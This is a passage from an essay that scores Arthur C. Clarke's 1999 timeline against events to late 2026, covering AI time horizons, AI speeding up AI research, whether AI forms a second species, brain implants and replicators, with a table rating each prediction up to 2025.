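| A wide range of tasks, with no deep gaps | Not settled | No figure yet |
| A skilled person's open-ended work, unaided | Not by December 2026 | Nearly 6 years so far |

The dates for conversation come from published experiments, and a model might have passed a little earlier if somebody had tested it. The date for breadth is a judgement, which could be February 2026 or before for a reader who accepts the Nature comment in full, or near the end of the year for one more impressed by ARC-AGI-3.

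A rough calculation from METR's trend suggests that models would reach year-long work tasks in the autumn of 2028, almost eight years after Clarke's date and a year before Kurzweil's 2029. A working year is about 2,000 hours, a little over six doublings from 27 hours, and each doubling takes 3.6 months. If real work lags behind by the factor of 33 that Naam found at OpenAI, that adds about five doublings, or another year and a half, and moves the date to the spring of 2030. Both dates assume that the pace holds, and Naam thinks the gap between forecasts and real work is growing. A longer time horizon also doesn't guarantee better judgement. METR's researchers rejected the tests that models designed for them because the tests weren't useful, not because they were too short.

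## "Two intelligent species" and the other entries about machines, minds and work

The second sentence of the 2020 entry is a separate claim from the first. If a laboratory built one machine that matched a person at everything and never built another, AI would have reached human level, but nobody would call that machine a species.

Biologists usually define a species as a group of organisms that can breed with one another. That definition doesn't work for software or for bacteria, which reproduce by dividing. A fairer test for machines would require a lasting population, reproduction, descent with change, and interests, meaning that things can go well or badly for the members.

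Clarke may have meant much less than this. If he used "species" only to mean a kind of thinking being, the second sentence repeats the first and comes true whenever AI reaches human level. But in his 1968 essay he expected machines to improve themselves with each generation, which comes close to reproduction and descent with change. The stricter reading therefore fits what he believed, whether or not he had it in mind in 1999.

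### Present AI as a species

A language model is a very large file of numbers, and a company can run thousands of copies of it at once. The copies are a population of a sort, though they last only as long as somebody pays for the computers. A species can depend on people to survive, as the domestic silk moth does. But a company can move all its customers to a new model in little more than a day, and nobody could replace every silk moth that quickly.

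Copying the file is easy, but the copies are identical, so the nearest thing to having offspring is making the next model. Until recently, people did nearly all of that work. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, the evaluator that produced the time-horizon figures, examined how far this had changed at that company. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal performance data, staffing figures and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

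The doubling is less certain than it sounds. METR's estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and theُ estimate fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how much of the speed-up AI caused.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what a doubling would imply for the researchers. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Progress comes from larger training runs and better methods, so if only the methods speed up, they must do so by more than a factor of two to double the total, and she uses a range of two to three. Finding better methods takes labour and computing for experiments. Her simple model weights the two equally, which makes the rate of discovery proportional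 to the square root of labour. Doubling the rate then takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine. Because the easy ideas also run out sooner, she raises her estimate to about ten times, close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report.

Her answer depends heavily on the equal weights. If labour counted for two-thirds instead of half, the same reasoning would give roughly three to five times before allowing for harder ideas.

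AI that makes people ten times as productive still isn't reproducing itself, because people are still doing part of the work. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's understanding that AI can't yet do major work by itself on the central steps of training a model. Anthropic's researchers told METR of signs that this could change soon. AI doesn't yet meet the test of reproduction, though it is closer than it was a year ago.

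AI passes the test of descent with change, because engineers build each model with data, code and methods from earlier ones and keep the changes that work, much as dog breeders do.

The Haaretz summary, which Hayadan carries, adds that artificial intelligence will develop faster than natural evolution. This was already true long before 2020, because nearly every technology changes faster than a species does. METR found that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it, while *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years. The remark is a bold forecast only if Clarke meant that the machines would develop themselves.

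Interests are the hardest criterion to apply, because there is no agreed test for them. A model works towards goals, but its maker or a user has usually set them. A model's statement that it wants to go on existing is weak evidence of interests, because it learned to write from people, most of whom want to go on existing. Whether any present model has interests of its own is an open question.

So AI could match people across a wide range of tasks by late 2026 without becoming a second species in the strict sense. Computer worms, which have no intelligence, have copied themselves from machine to machine since the 1980s, and a worm that changed as it spread would in some ways be closer to a species than a chatbot is.

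### Electronic monitoring

In the Reader's Digest text, electronic monitoring "virtually phases out professional criminals" in 2009. The Worcester list, which Kurzweil posted, puts this in 2010 and has people protesting against "big brother". Clarke didn't explain how it would work in either version. Presumably criminals would give up once cameras and trackers made getting caught almost certain.

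The monitoring did arrive. Phones record where their owners go, and cameras cover many city centres. AI has made the cameras far more useful by picking out faces and number plates in footage that no police force has the staff to watch.

Professional crime survived anyway, and much of it moved online, where a fraudster can steal from somebody in another country without passing a camera. Anderson counts the entry as a miss, although he notes that electronic monitoring may save prison systems money. The Worcester wording is more accurate because in it monitoring eliminates only "many forms of criminal activity". Some crimes, such as bank robbery in the United States, have become much rarer since 1999, though monitoring is only one of the reasons.

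### The Braincap

In Clarke's timeline, a full scientific understanding of the senses leads to the Braincap in 2025. Its signals bypass the eyes, ears and skin, so the wearer can enter any experience, real or imaginary. Doctors use it to feel a weakened version of their patients' symptoms, and lying becomes impossible. In the Haaretz summary, wearers can also connect to other people's minds, an idea Clarke had already used in his novel *3001*.

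Engineers treat putting sensations into a brain and getting information out of it as separate problems, and progress on the first is slow. In October 2026 Rush University Medical Center in Chicago announced that surgeons had given a third blind patient an implant that stimulates the brain's visual area. Laws (2026) reports in *Scientists test brain implant that could help people with total blindness see* that the team compares the result to looking through the holes of a kitchen colander. Patients can't use it to read, watch television or recognise a face. The device has taken almost thirty years to develop, so work on it began at about the time Clarke wrote the timeline.

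Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, plans a similar device called Blindsight. It would turn a camera's pictures into electrical pulses that make the brain's visual area produce spots of light. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page lists the human trial as upcoming and describes an earlier implant in a blind cat. On 3 December 2026 Musk said the first human operation was imminent, according to zhangguanghua (2026) in *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon*. The product nearest to ordinary patients is Science Corp's implant, which sits in the eye rather than bypassing it. Landymore (2026) reports in *Eye Implant That Restores Vision to the Blind Cleared for Sale* that the company can now sell it in Europe.

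Getting information out of the brain has gone much better. Casey Harrell, who has the paralysing nerve disease ALS, speaks through an implant developed at the University of California, Davis. Constantin (2026), in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, reports that Harrell has used it to produce two million words at 56 words a minute, without researchers present, and that he works full time. The 99% figure in the title comes from controlled tests. In September 2026 the company Paradromics announced that the first person to receive its implant had chosen her own words in real time and talked to her grandchildren on the phone.

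These devices don't make lying impossible. Harrell's implant picks up the brain signals for the words he is trying to say, so it would decode a false sentence as readily as a true one. A lie detector would have to read what a person believes, which is much harder. The devices also don't pass one person's pain to another.

They also require surgery, whereas Clarke imagined a helmet. Alexander's *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* describes the leading systems as moving from small early studies into pivotal trials, the larger studies that regulators rely on for approval. Tu's *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (2026) finds that the safety evidence is fragmented and comes from small groups of patients. A healthy person is unlikely to accept surgery on that evidence for entertainment. The entry had come partly true by 2025, since direct input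 to the brain was possible in a very crude form, though the helmet doesn't exist.

### The Universal Replicator and the end of work

Clarke's timeline places the Universal Replicator in 2040. The machine uses nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, to build an object from raw materials and a description of its molecular structure. People can use it to make diamonds or gourmet meals out of dirt. The Haaretz journalist noted that Clarke had described such a machine as early as 1959, and that the engineer Eric Drexler had the same vision. No present machine comes close. A 3D printer can't turn dirt into food; it only shapes plastic or metal that a factory has already made.

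In Clarke's timeline, machines reach human level in 2020, but people keep working for another twenty years, until the replicator, which can make a meal from dirt, ends work. Doctors and lawyers are still practising in the Braincap entry, five years after the second species appears. This is odd, because a machine that could do everything a lawyer does would threaten the lawyer's job long before anyone could build a replicator.

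Clarke seems to have thought of work mainly as growing and making things. In the Reader's Digest text, farming and industry disappear "along with work", and then the arts, entertainment and education flourish. But a replicator can't teach a class or nurse a patient, so a large share of the jobs in a modern economy would remain. In the Worcester list, "the only thing that has value is information" once the replicator exists, but people could presumably still earn a living by producing information, unless human-level machines did that too. Ending work would therefore require both the replicator and human-level AI, and Clarke never connected the two.

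### The robots that reached the stars first

In the Worcester list, humans follow robots to nearby stars, leaving in 2095. A probe that left in 2050 would have to average almost a tenth of the speed of light to reach even the nearest star by 2095. That is more than 1,500 times as fast as Voyager 1, the most distant spacecraft. Clarke dates his near-light-speed engine to 2095, too late for the probe to use. The probe would need capable AI, because a question sent home from the nearest star would take more than eight years to get an answer. Nobody has launched such a probe, with 69 years left until 2095.

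### Scoring the entries from 2001 to 2025

The table covers every entry up to 2025 in the Reader's Digest text reproduced by Flashbak. An entry counts as "happened" if everything in it took place by the end of its listed year, and as "partly" if only some of its events did. The two entries for 2009 are unrelated, so each has its own row.

| Year | Entry | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Cassini explores Saturn; Galileo continues at Jupiter | Partly | Galileo did; Cassini arrived in 2004 |
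| 2002 | Low-temperature nuclear power on sale | No | Nobody has made it work |
| 2003 | Carmakers get five years to drop fuel; Mars Surveyor launched | No | No such order; NASA sent two other robots to Mars |
| 2004 | First publicly admitted human clone | No | Nobody has shown that one exists |
| 2005 | Mars Surveyor sends back a sample | No | No Mars sample has reached Earth |
| 2006 | Last coal mine closes | No | Mines still produce billions of tonnes a year |
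| 2008 | Accidental nuclear explosion, then disarmament | No | Neither happened |
| 2009 | Quantum generators | No | No such device exists |
| 2009 | Monitoring nearly ends professional crime | No | Monitoring spread; the criminals remained |
| 2011 | Giant octopus; larger creatures on Europa | No | No such octopus; no probe has drilled on Europa |
| 2012 | Aerospace-planes in commercial service | No | Virgin Galactic's short flights began in 2023 |
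| 2013 | Prince Harry flies in space | No | He hasn't |
| 2014 | Work starts on an orbiting Hilton | No | The shuttles had retired in 2011 |
| 2015 | Complete control of atoms; copper dearer than gold | No | Gold still costs thousands of times more |
| 2016 | Megawatt-hour replaces money | No | Countries kept their currencies |
| 2017 | Clarke stays at the Hilton | No | He died in 2008 |
| 2019 | Meteor hits the Arctic; asteroid defence begins | Partly | No impact, but asteroid searches were running |
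| 2020 | AI reaches human level; two intelligent species | No | Not by that date |
| 2021 | Humans land on Mars | No | Nobody has gone |
| 2023 | Imitation dinosaurs cloned | No | Nobody has made one |
| 2024 | Alien signal from the galactic centre | No | Astronomers found none |
| 2025 | Direct input to the senses; the Braincap | Partly | Crude implants, no helmet |

Of the 22 entries, three partly happened and 19 did not happen. Some of these ratings are debatable. The asteroid searches had begun before Clarke wrote the list, so "partly" is generous for the 2019 entry, and someone else might also rate the monitoring entry "partly".

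The total of 19 misses exaggerates how many separate mistakes Clarke made. The new car engines and the closing of the coal mines depended on cold fusion. The control of atoms, which Clarke called an "inevitable by-product" of the quantum generator, depended on that device, and so did the appeal of the megawatt-hour as money. Six of the misses therefore come from two imaginary power sources, and two more come from an imaginary hotel. Others, such as Prince Harry's flight, were jokes, and Clarke was probably glad to be wrong about the nuclear explosion. Anderson warns against calculating a success rate for Clarke, because by the end of his career Clarke seemed to be making predictions largely for his own amusement.

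The energy entries also rested on doubtful physics, and readers could have known this at the time. Atomic nuclei repel each other and normally need enormous heat to fuse. Two chemists announced tabletop fusion in 1989, but other laboratories had failed to reproduce it. The Haaretz journalist wrote in 2000 that most physicists would find Clarke's hopes for it far-fetched, and called power from empty space "highly speculative". In quantum theory, empty space has some energy, but it is already at the lowest possible level, so a generator could not keep drawing on it.

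Human-level AI didn't need new physics, since human brains show that matter can think, and computers were improving every year. The table marks both AI and cold fusion "No", although AI advanced very quickly after 2020 and cold fusion is no nearer to the market than it was in 1999. If Clarke had allowed himself until December 2026, there would be a good case for upgrading only two of the 19 misses. These are the aerospace-plane, if brief trips to the edge of space count, and AI, if "human level" means handling a wide range of intellectual tasks.

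The tally is therefore poor evidence about whether human-level AI was possible or close. It is more useful for judging Clarke's dates, since no entry came true in full and on time.
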